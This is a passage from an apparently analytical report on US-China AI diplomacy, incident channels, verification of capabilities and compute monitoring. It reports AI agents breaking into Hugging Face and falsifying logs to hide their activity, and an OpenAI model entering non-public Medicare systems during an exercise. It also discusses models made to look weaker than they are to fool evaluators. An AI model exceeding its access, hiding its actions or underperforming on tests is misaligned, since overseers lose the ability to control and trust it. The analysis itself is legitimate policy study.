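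The dates suggest that the Go matches were not the only cause of the plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, dated it 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game, which is very little time to agree on targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 across many ministries. Lee Sedol's match took place 16 months before the plan, but planning was already under way by then. In July 2015 the State Council had listed AI among eleven priorities in "Internet Plus", its policy for bringing digital technology into the rest of the economy. The Chinese Academy of Engineering began a study of national AI strategy around the end of that year. In May 2016, ten weeks after Lee's defeat, four government agencies issued a three-year AI plan, which they are unlikely to have written from scratch in that time.

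China was also watching the United States, where the White House published a strategic plan for AI research in October 2016. Those drafting China's plan cited the strategies of developed countries as a reason to move faster. AlphaGo probably raised AI's priority and helped its supporters win funding, much as Sputnik strengthened an existing campaign for military spending. China would very likely have had a national AI plan anyway, perhaps a later or smaller one.

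China also learned how AlphaGo worked. DeepMind had described the program's method in a scientific journal in January 2016, before the match with Lee. The Chinese company Tencent then built its own Go program, Fine Art, which won an international tournament for Go programs in March 2017. A follower can move quickly when it knows both that something works and how it works.

But a Go program isn't dangerous, so the episode can't show how a government reacts to news of a dangerous capability. Beijing also didn't have to choose between developing AI quickly and regulating it. Its 2017 plan set industrial targets and aimed to have initial AI laws and safety assessments in place by 2025.

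### News of a dangerous model

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a closer test. When it appeared in April 2026, it was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models, and governments outside the United States had no control over who could use it.

In June, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away. It told boards and executives to make sure their defences would hold up in a real attack and to use AI to strengthen them.

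Four of the five members lag far behind the fifth in AI, and the advice they signed was defensive. Better defences reduce what an attacker can gain, whoever builds the model, and they threaten no other state. But they don't slow anyone's AI development, and organisations that defend themselves with AI will want the best models, which mostly come from the race leader.

Mythos was only part of the reason for the warning. Officials told Axios that it was urgent partly because Chinese and Japanese models were improving fast and had caught up more than intelligence agencies expected. Mythos had shown what a model could do to computer networks, and the cheaper models behind it suggested that many more people would soon be able to do the same.

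About two weeks before the warning, the US Commerce Department placed Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Foreign users regained access only weeks later, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. States that depended on American AI now knew that Washington could cut off their access, which mattered as much to their plans as anything they had learned about the models' strength.

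Some companies saw a commercial opportunity. Tokyo-based Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", aiming at customers who feared losing access rather than those who feared a cyberattack. Fugu Ultra switches between publicly available models from other laboratories, and the claim that it matches Mythos comes from Sakana itself. The product gave customers less independence than the advertisement promised, because Sakana still relied on US laboratories' work.

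Other efforts were already under way before the news about Mythos, so it did not cause them. In June the Italian company Domyn announced an open model for all 24 official EU languages, but such a project takes many months to prepare. The EU had announced its programme of very large AI computing sites in 2025, a year before Mythos Preview. Chinese developers were also trying to catch up before Mythos Preview appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to train their models on answers from its model Claude.

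The clearest request for help came in September, when the 22 leaders appealed for expertise and ways of evaluating AI. This was five months after Mythos Preview, and AI systems had by then broken into other organisations' computers. Either could have prompted the appeal.

On 23 September Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. A briefing like this has an advantage over a private warning because every member, including China, hears the same account and knows the others have heard it. That is close to the common knowledge that Abraham and colleagues think coordination requires. But the speakers were selling the systems they described, which gave a suspicious government a reason to discount the briefing. The briefing cannot have produced the US-China agreement to hold formal talks on AI, because negotiators had reached it three days earlier.

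### What the United States and China have discussed

Those talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that it was extremely important for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead.

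If Bessent is right, a lagging state becomes more willing to talk once it knows it is behind. But he had a political reason to say so, since the argument let him defend both the race and the talks. China had also been willing to discuss AI before Mythos existed. Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on the subject in May 2024, two years before the Beijing summit.

The topics changed over the following months:

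| 2026 | What the two governments discussed or agreed |
|---|---|
| May, Beijing summit | Keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state groups |
| 20 September, first AI dialogue | Runaway AI agents as well, and an emergency line |
| 25 September, Washington summit | A continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents |
| 10 November, Bessent's speech | A planned exchange of methods for testing models before release |
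| 19 November, Shenzhen summit | Human involvement in major military decisions |

This change of topics is better evidence of the effect of news than the talks themselves. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. VOA reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Two months later, Bessent listed runaway agents first among the risks he wanted the two countries to discuss, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also blamed OpenAI's managers for the break-in and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

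An incident channel is a much more natural response to that kind of accident than to news that a rival has a better model, so the accident probably shaped what the governments discussed. It didn't start the talks, because the governments had already planned to continue the discussion they began in May.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the September dialogue and that officials prepared the next round through the two countries' trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also reports that the first exchange was part of trade consultations. Using the trade channel made the talks easy to arrange, since the two teams already met regularly, but it also meant that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt them.

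### Two lists of topics

The two governments described the September agreement in similar terms but named the talks differently. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue". Neither gave much detail. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

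China had set out two conditions before the talks, in a post by its state broadcaster around the start of September. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States prove its rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits, before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks.

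The incident channel is easy to reconcile with the first condition because neither side loses ground by reporting an accident. The second condition is harder, although the Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met it, since several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. But it also describes the federal system for reviewing new models as secret, and Beijing is unlikely to be reassured by rules it can't read.

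After the September summit a Chinese commentary account, 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on people involved in the negotiations to describe three possible aims for November:

- a shared way to grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report
- a fuller Chinese role in discussions of AI, and a hearing for other countries

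The account argued that reporting matters for learning as well as for emergencies. Without a record of past cases, neither country can see how the risks are changing.

Bessent gave a different list in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss keeping the technology under human judgement and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but he did not commit to limiting development.

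China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Only incident reporting appears clearly on both lists.

Exchanging test methods could still help with disclosure. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests when they disagreed about how far V4 Pro lagged. Such disputes would be easier to settle if both countries ran the same tests. But the exchange would reveal internal capability only if each side also ran the tests on its unreleased models and shared the results.

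It is unclear whether the November exchange took place or whether the incident channel is working. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the exchange for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as due that month. Bessent did not say in his November remarks whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The talks are therefore evidence that the two governments were willing to set up ways of informing each other, but they do not yet show how either behaves when informed that way.

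Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen summit that AI should not take major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting included this. Biden and Xi had publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers more decisions, but its exact terms are unknown. It limits how the two countries use AI but not how fast they develop it.

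### A three-month delay with a friendly government

An accident in Australia shows how slowly news of an incident can travel even when there is no rivalry. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government in September. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

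For about two of the three months, OpenAI did not know what its own model had done. A hotline between governments cannot shorten that part of the delay, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A hotline might even add steps, since the developer would first tell its own government, whose officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on.

Suppose a US model had entered a Chinese government database instead, on the same timetable. Chinese security staff might have noticed the intrusion in June and traced it to American servers. They would have had to decide whether it was an attack before the explanation arrived in September. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He considers it unclear how either government would assure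 the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A channel could help more if the victim used it first. Beijing could ask Washington about an intrusion in June, and US officials could ask the laboratories to check their logs. This would replace a three-month wait with a search that might take days, but Beijing would have to reveal that someone had got in and how it knew.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would also have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He thinks a likely trigger for an alert is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down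 a hospital.

The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because no patient data seems to have been exposed and no service stopped. A high threshold keeps the channel free for emergencies. A low one gives each side regular practice in using the channel and a better record of what goes wrong, but it also reveals more, because a rival learns from each report what a developer's systems can do and how well the developer controls them. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects this information.

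Some Americans want to reveal more. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a powerful way to influence China is to show honestly what Americans are observing and how they are responding. She considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress recommended opening the September dialogue with a technical briefing on the attack and letting the Chinese side ask questions.

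A briefing like that resembles the 1962 American speech about nuclear locks in that the United States would benefit if Chinese developers avoided the same mistake. It would be riskier than the speech, because explaining how hundreds of agents broke into a company and covered their tracks also reveals what they can do. Beijing might tighten its own safeguards, want such agents for itself, or both.

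### Talking about danger without slowing down

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says cooperation is complicated because China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. This may explain why the two countries haven't gone further, even if Bessent was right that the American lead had brought China to the table. According to VOA, McGuire thinks the September results may be near the most that current relations allow. He also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

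McGuire's view resembles the case in Stafford and Trager's model where the gap is narrow and the laggard refuses to give up the race. It is also compatible with Bessent's, because a lead of six or seven months could make China want to discuss accidents but still leave it unwilling to stop developing AI. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks, so news that China had closed the gap could make the Americans less willing to continue them.

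Trump has said that he won't let safety measures make the United States lose its lead. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He told CBS that he wasn't against guardrails but didn't want to come second to China. In Shenzhen, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology but said people had to be careful with it. After the trip, he said that the two countries could create safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

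Bessent gives a different reason for not slowing down. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, because "the Chinese won't pause." Better information could in principle remove that reason, if China offered to slow down and the United States could see that it was doing so. It would not remove Trump's reason, because he thinks the winner takes everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up before both hold back, and a president with that belief has little reason to allow it.

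The United States was also trying to widen its lead while it talked. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official would find it hard to tell from this whether Washington was worried about security or competition, the distinction Beijing had asked for.

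Xi has been more willing to speak about AI's dangers. In Shenzhen he called on the two countries to guard against its safety risks together and keep it under human control. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Neither statement committed China to developing AI more slowly.

Chinese experts responded more directly in early December, after Amodei and Altman published new appeals for caution on 30 November. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong where several Chinese experts rejected the calls to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development came first. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong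 Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, said scientific evidence and the market should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake.

They didn't deny the danger. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who moderated the forum, said that AI systems had already begun to help improve their successors, the development that most worries Amodei and Altman. These experts advise the government and don't speak for it, but their answer suggests that people in a lagging state can accept a warning and still reject the remedy offered with it, especially when both come from the leading companies. Gong proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. That would give China the domestic reporting system that Triolo says the incident channel needs.

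## Can a race leader be believed without giving its technology away?

Gong's distrust of people with interests at stake applies to almost anything a race leader tells its rivals. A leader has reason to exaggerate its lead if it wants the lagging state to give up, and to understate it if it fears sabotage or a sprint. The lagging state knows this, so it learns little from a bare statement. Proof would be more convincing, but a leader often cannot prove what a system can do without giving away part of the technology.

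### Why a state with proof may keep quiet

*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) uses an episode from the American Civil War to show that a strong side can sometimes prove its strength while losing almost nothing by doing so. In September 1862, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had heard claims of superior strength before and asked to see the army. A Confederate commander rode along the lines with him while he counted the guns, and Wilder surrendered.

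Lindsey argues that a strong state may hide its strength when the other side could use the information to prepare. If revealing strength never carried this risk, strong states would do it to get better terms, and everyone would conclude that a state that showed nothing had nothing to show. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies secretly developed mobile harbours, which let them invade where the Germans had weaker defences. Revealing the harbours would have proved the Allies' strength but spoiled the plan.

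An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. A state has a secret plan of attack that gives it an 80% chance of winning if its rival guards the wrong place and a 40% chance if the rival guards the right one. Each side's losses from war equal 10% of the value of what they are fighting over. If the state reveals the plan, the rival guards the right place and the two settle peacefully, with the state getting 40% of what is in dispute. If the state keeps the plan secret and fights, it gets more than 40% on average, even after subtracting its losses from war, whenever the rival has more than a 25% chance of guarding the wrong place.

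In Lindsey's model, weak states hide their capabilities too, because a rival that overestimates them may spread its defences too thinly. A rival therefore learns little about a state's strength from its silence. If the United States or China says nothing about what its unreleased AI systems can do, the other should not assume that those systems can do nothing new.

A secret capability can also become worthless once a rival learns of it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them harder to find. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover part of its ability to track them. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if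 it can be duplicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

On this reasoning, a leader whose AI has found only one serious flaw in a rival's networks should keep it secret, because the rival would fix it. If the AI can find hundreds, the leader can reveal one as proof without losing much. When the secret is a better way of building AI, the rival is more likely to copy it than to look for a defence, and how fast it can copy it depends partly on its supply of chips.

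A leader may also be protecting secrets that a rival has already stolen. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, in which Chinese hackers had been inside critical US infrastructure for years before Americans discovered them in 2023. Disclosing such secrets does the leader little harm and may earn it some trust, but the leader seldom knows what its rival has.

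### What inspectors learn by accident

Inspections can settle doubts that statements cannot, but they also reveal more than inspectors came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many agreements. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government would gain by using the information to attack or build more weapons.

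The first requirement can be written as an inequality. If one ignores the discounting of future gains, a state will keep to a deal when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state could lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

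With S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1, monitors must catch at least 31% of unfinished efforts if λ is 20%, and at least 57% if λ is 30%. If inspections thorough enough to catch more than half would also show the inspecting side how to cripple the other's programme, a deal is possible when λ is 20% but not when it is 30%. AI that speeds up research could raise λ in this way, because it would make a secret project more likely to succeed between one check and the next.

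Coe and Vaynman show that without the side effect, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look more closely. They find the problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Iraq shows how a refusal to be inspected can mislead. It had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. But Iraq also had reason to fear spying. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency responsible for his personal security while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Similarly,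 an AI developer that turns inspectors away may be running a secret project or only protecting itself from spies.

AI is probably a severe case of this problem. The code, logs and training records that would show how fast a developer is moving are also the ones a rival would need to catch up. An inspection could reveal weaknesses too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A leading laboratory with poor security would have a similar reason to refuse inspections, because a rival that learned of the weakness could steal its models.

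How much a leader loses from an inspection also depends on what the other side can do with the information. The Confederates lost nothing by showing Wilder their guns, because his garrison was surrounded. A state only six or seven months behind in AI could make much better use of what it saw. Inspections are therefore least risky for a leader that is far ahead. Relatedly, Kydd finds in *Arms Races and Arms Control* that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed, in a dispute where uncertainty could lead to war.

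### What each kind of evidence proves

A leader can show that its model is able to solve a hard problem by having the model solve it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the leader lacks the ability, because the developer may not have tried very hard or may have a better model elsewhere. Most evidence therefore sets a lower limit on what the leader can do, but not an upper limit. This makes it easier for the leader to convince a rival that its AI is powerful than to reassure the rival that its AI has limits.

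**Benchmark scores** reveal almost nothing about how a model works, but they are weak evidence when outsiders cannot run the model. The developer may have trained it on the test questions or published the best of many attempts. New questions written by the rival would rule out training on the test, but they would not make a low score believable, since a developer that wants to seem harmless can test its model carelessly. Publishing a hard test of a dangerous ability also gives other developers a goal to work toward.

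**Live demonstrations** are harder to fake, especially if the rival chooses the problems. Mathematics suits this because experts can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. In October 2026 OpenAI published proofs from an unreleased model. Foreign governments could therefore learn something about a system they could not buy or test, but only when OpenAI chose to tell them. The proofs don't show how long the model had existed, or how much computing power and human help it needed.

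A theorem also remains true after a rival reads it, whereas a demonstrated cyberattack may stop working once the target fixes the flaw. But an impressive demonstration may encourage followers, and if the leader answers thousands of questions, followers can train their own models on the answers (distillation).

**Incident reports** are fairly credible because they embarrass the developer, and the victim can often confirm them from its own logs. They can also reveal a developer's internal capabilities. The Medicare breach, for example, gave Australia evidence of what OpenAI's models could do in an internal exercise. A report that gives only the date, the target and the damage reveals much less about methods than a full account of the model's steps.

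Evidence of **misaligned behaviour**, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, is easy to forge if it consists only of transcripts. A leader could instead share the experiment and let the lagging state repeat it on its own models. If those models behaved the same way, the lagging state would not need to trust the leader. Sharing the experiment would give away some testing techniques but not the model. This approach fails if the behaviour appears only in models more capable than any the lagging state has, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

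**Training methods** are credible evidence because a rival can try them, but by then it has the technology. Even sharing safety methods can give away useful technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, as a technique that improves both safety and performance.

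Sharing **model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training, gives away the most technology. A rival with the weights can run any test it likes, but it can also remove the safeguards and use the model itself. It still cannot be sure that the leader has no better model, which is why Goldstein and Salib rejected a simple exchange of models.

Showing that something does not exist takes much wider access. After the 2003 invasion allowed it to search the country, a US-led team established that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Reassuring a lagging state about AI would similarly require monitoring the leader's whole effort over time, through people inside its laboratories or checks on its chips.

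### Showing the result and hiding the method

A state can reveal some facts about a technology and keep others secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, suggests that a navy could reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance but keep the missile's technical details secret. Its rival would then know about the threat without learning how to counter it.

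American and Soviet negotiators did something similar in the 1980s, when they agreed to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

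The equivalent for AI might be a test on a sealed computer that reports only whether a model is above an agreed limit. The rival could test the leader's model without seeing it or showing the leader the questions. Researchers have built early versions of test environments that keep the questions private.

But a developer can make a model look weaker than it is much more easily than a factory can disguise a large missile. Before trusting a result below the limit, a rival would need to know that the testers had brought out the model's full abilities. The techniques for doing this are sensitive because a rival could also use them to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. The leader may therefore have to choose between a test that gives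 away sensitive techniques and one its rival does not believe.

Supervised access would avoid part of this problem. The rival's scientists could question the model on the leader's premises, using their own techniques and following up suspicious answers. The leader would keep the weights and could limit the number of questions so that the scientists did not leave with enough answers to train a model on. The scientists would still learn what the model could do and perhaps how to get around its safeguards. The leader would also have to guard against tampering, and the scientists could not be sure they were questioning the leader's best model.

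### Whose evaluators would Beijing trust?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators who stay could follow unreleased models as they are developed, and Fudenberg and Koh think rivals need this kind of ongoing view. How much a lagging state would learn depends on what the evaluators may see, whom they may tell, and whether the company can remove them for findings it dislikes.

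Coe and Vaynman think that a third party could in principle remove the conflict between openness and security by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state has complied. But they say a state may not accept such a monitor, because it may fear that the monitor is biased and will hide the other side's violations, or that the other side's spies have penetrated it. Beijing would fear bias if American evaluators monitored an American company, and Washington would fear spying if the evaluators were Chinese.

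How much a clean report should reassure Beijing depends on how likely Beijing thinks the evaluators are to be secretly serving Washington. Suppose Beijing initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be keeping or breaking an agreed limit. Suppose also that an honest evaluator never accuses a compliant developer and catches 90% of violators, while an evaluator serving Washington clears every developer.

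| Chance that the evaluator serves Washington | Beijing's confidence in the developer after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 80% | 55% |

At the bottom of the table, a clean report barely changes Beijing's mind. But in every row, Beijing would believe a report of a violation, because neither kind of evaluator would invent one. Evaluators from the leader's country are therefore more useful for reporting violations by their own side than for reassuring its rival.

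A second evaluator would help if its loyalties were independent of the first one's. If each had a 40% chance of serving Washington, two clean reports would raise Beijing's confidence to 83%. Evaluators who are both independent and competent would be hard to find. Britain's AISI has tested leading Chinese and American models, but Beijing could easily see it as part of the American side because a Five Eyes government runs it.

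The rivals could instead develop the testing tools together, which would give each more reason to trust the results. Each would have to watch for hidden flaws that let the other fake compliance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find such flaws. Hostility does not rule out this kind of joint work, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War.

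### Safety knowledge that is easier to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers two areas of cooperation least risky. One is joint work on ways to check claims, and the other is agreeing on protocols, such as how to report an incident or when a risk becomes unacceptable. Shared computing facilities and joint evaluations of models are harder.

Verification is safer than evaluation because it can be limited to confirming what a state has already claimed. An evaluation tests what a model can do, so it may reveal capabilities that nobody expected. The later Open Skies Treaty shows how rivals can limit what an inspection reveals. Its members could fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors that recorded no more than an agreed level of detail. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.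 These limits addressed the kind of fear that had led the Soviet Union to refuse Eisenhower's proposal in 1955.

Protocols are safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Rivals could also agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft without describing their own defences, though they would have to avoid revealing weak points. Scientific reviews carry even less risk. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in an international report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. Such a report gives rivals a shared account of the public evidence, but they cannot use it to learn what is happening inside a laboratory.

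The topics that are safest to discuss therefore reveal the least about the leader's own systems, but working on them is still useful preparation. If two governments have already agreed on what counts as an incident and how to test a model, they will have less to argue about when one of them reports something alarming.

### When a warning looks like a trick

A leader that wants its rival to slow down would warn of danger whether or not the danger was real. The rival may therefore dismiss a sincere warning as a ploy, particularly if it has studied how the United States has used disclosure. According to Green and Long, American officials in the 1980s apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real while misleading it about how they worked. An article in War on the Rocks recommends revealing some capabilities and hiding others to make rivals waste resources. It cites the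 unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as a success.

A leader could also waste a rival's resources by inventing a danger. The rival might assign its best researchers to a problem that does not exist or abandon a promising method. US chip controls give China further reason to distrust US warnings.

Restraint by the leader itself would be better evidence. A leader that slows down gives up part of its lead, and it gains safety in return only if the danger is real rather than invented. But a leader could announce a pause and carry on in secret. It might also pause for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of computing power, and present this as caution.

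A warning is also easier to believe if the leader asks for nothing in return. When the United States described its nuclear locks in 1962, Soviet officials could judge for themselves whether the idea was useful, and adopting it would not require giving up any weapons. The closest equivalent in AI would be an experiment that Chinese researchers could run on Chinese models, published without a request that China slow down. If the experiment exposed a serious fault in those models, China would have a reason to act even if it believed nothing else the United States said.

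## What can compute monitoring reveal, and what does it miss?

A government can count a rival's chips even if it doubts everything the rival says about AI. Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips that few companies can make, in data centres that are hard to hide. Compute monitoring means tracking the chips, the data centres and their use to infer what AI a state is developing. An observer starts with the number of chips sold, then has to work out where they are, how much computing power each site holds, what its owner does with it, and what the resulting model can do, with less and less evidence for each.

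### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the AI chip supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor. ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip.

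No such inspections exist yet, so researchers estimate chip totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases its estimates on earnings reports, company disclosures and industry analysts' work. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

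National totals are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16 to 1. The two figures may cover different chips, but an official could easily see only one of them.

Much of the uncertainty about China comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips of different strengths into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million).

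Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the amount each sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the estimates are not fully independent, but their rough agreement is reassuring.

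The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators detect 25% of it, but the true share could be 10% or 80%. The American think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

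China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Including chips acquired by other means, its total at the end of 2025 was between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. A US official who knew the first figure exactly would still be unsure of the total by a factor of nearly two.

Customs records can help detect possible server smuggling, but they can't show which company received the servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

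A national total also does not show whether any one developer has enough chips for a frontier model. Together, the smuggled chips had about as much computing power as Elon Musk's AI company was using at the time, but one dealer described customers who ordered 200 or 300 at once. The total also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice US rules generally allowed until November 2026.

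### Finding the buildings

Large AI sites need so much power and construction work that they are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will use enough electricity for the population of Seattle and take a few thousand workers about two years to build.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find such sites using news reports, permits and satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most sites in the database are American.

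Satellite images are especially good for checking an owner's claims about a site whose location is already known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by Khazna, a company building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August.

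Satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown sites or following what happens in finished ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

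### From cooling fans to computing power

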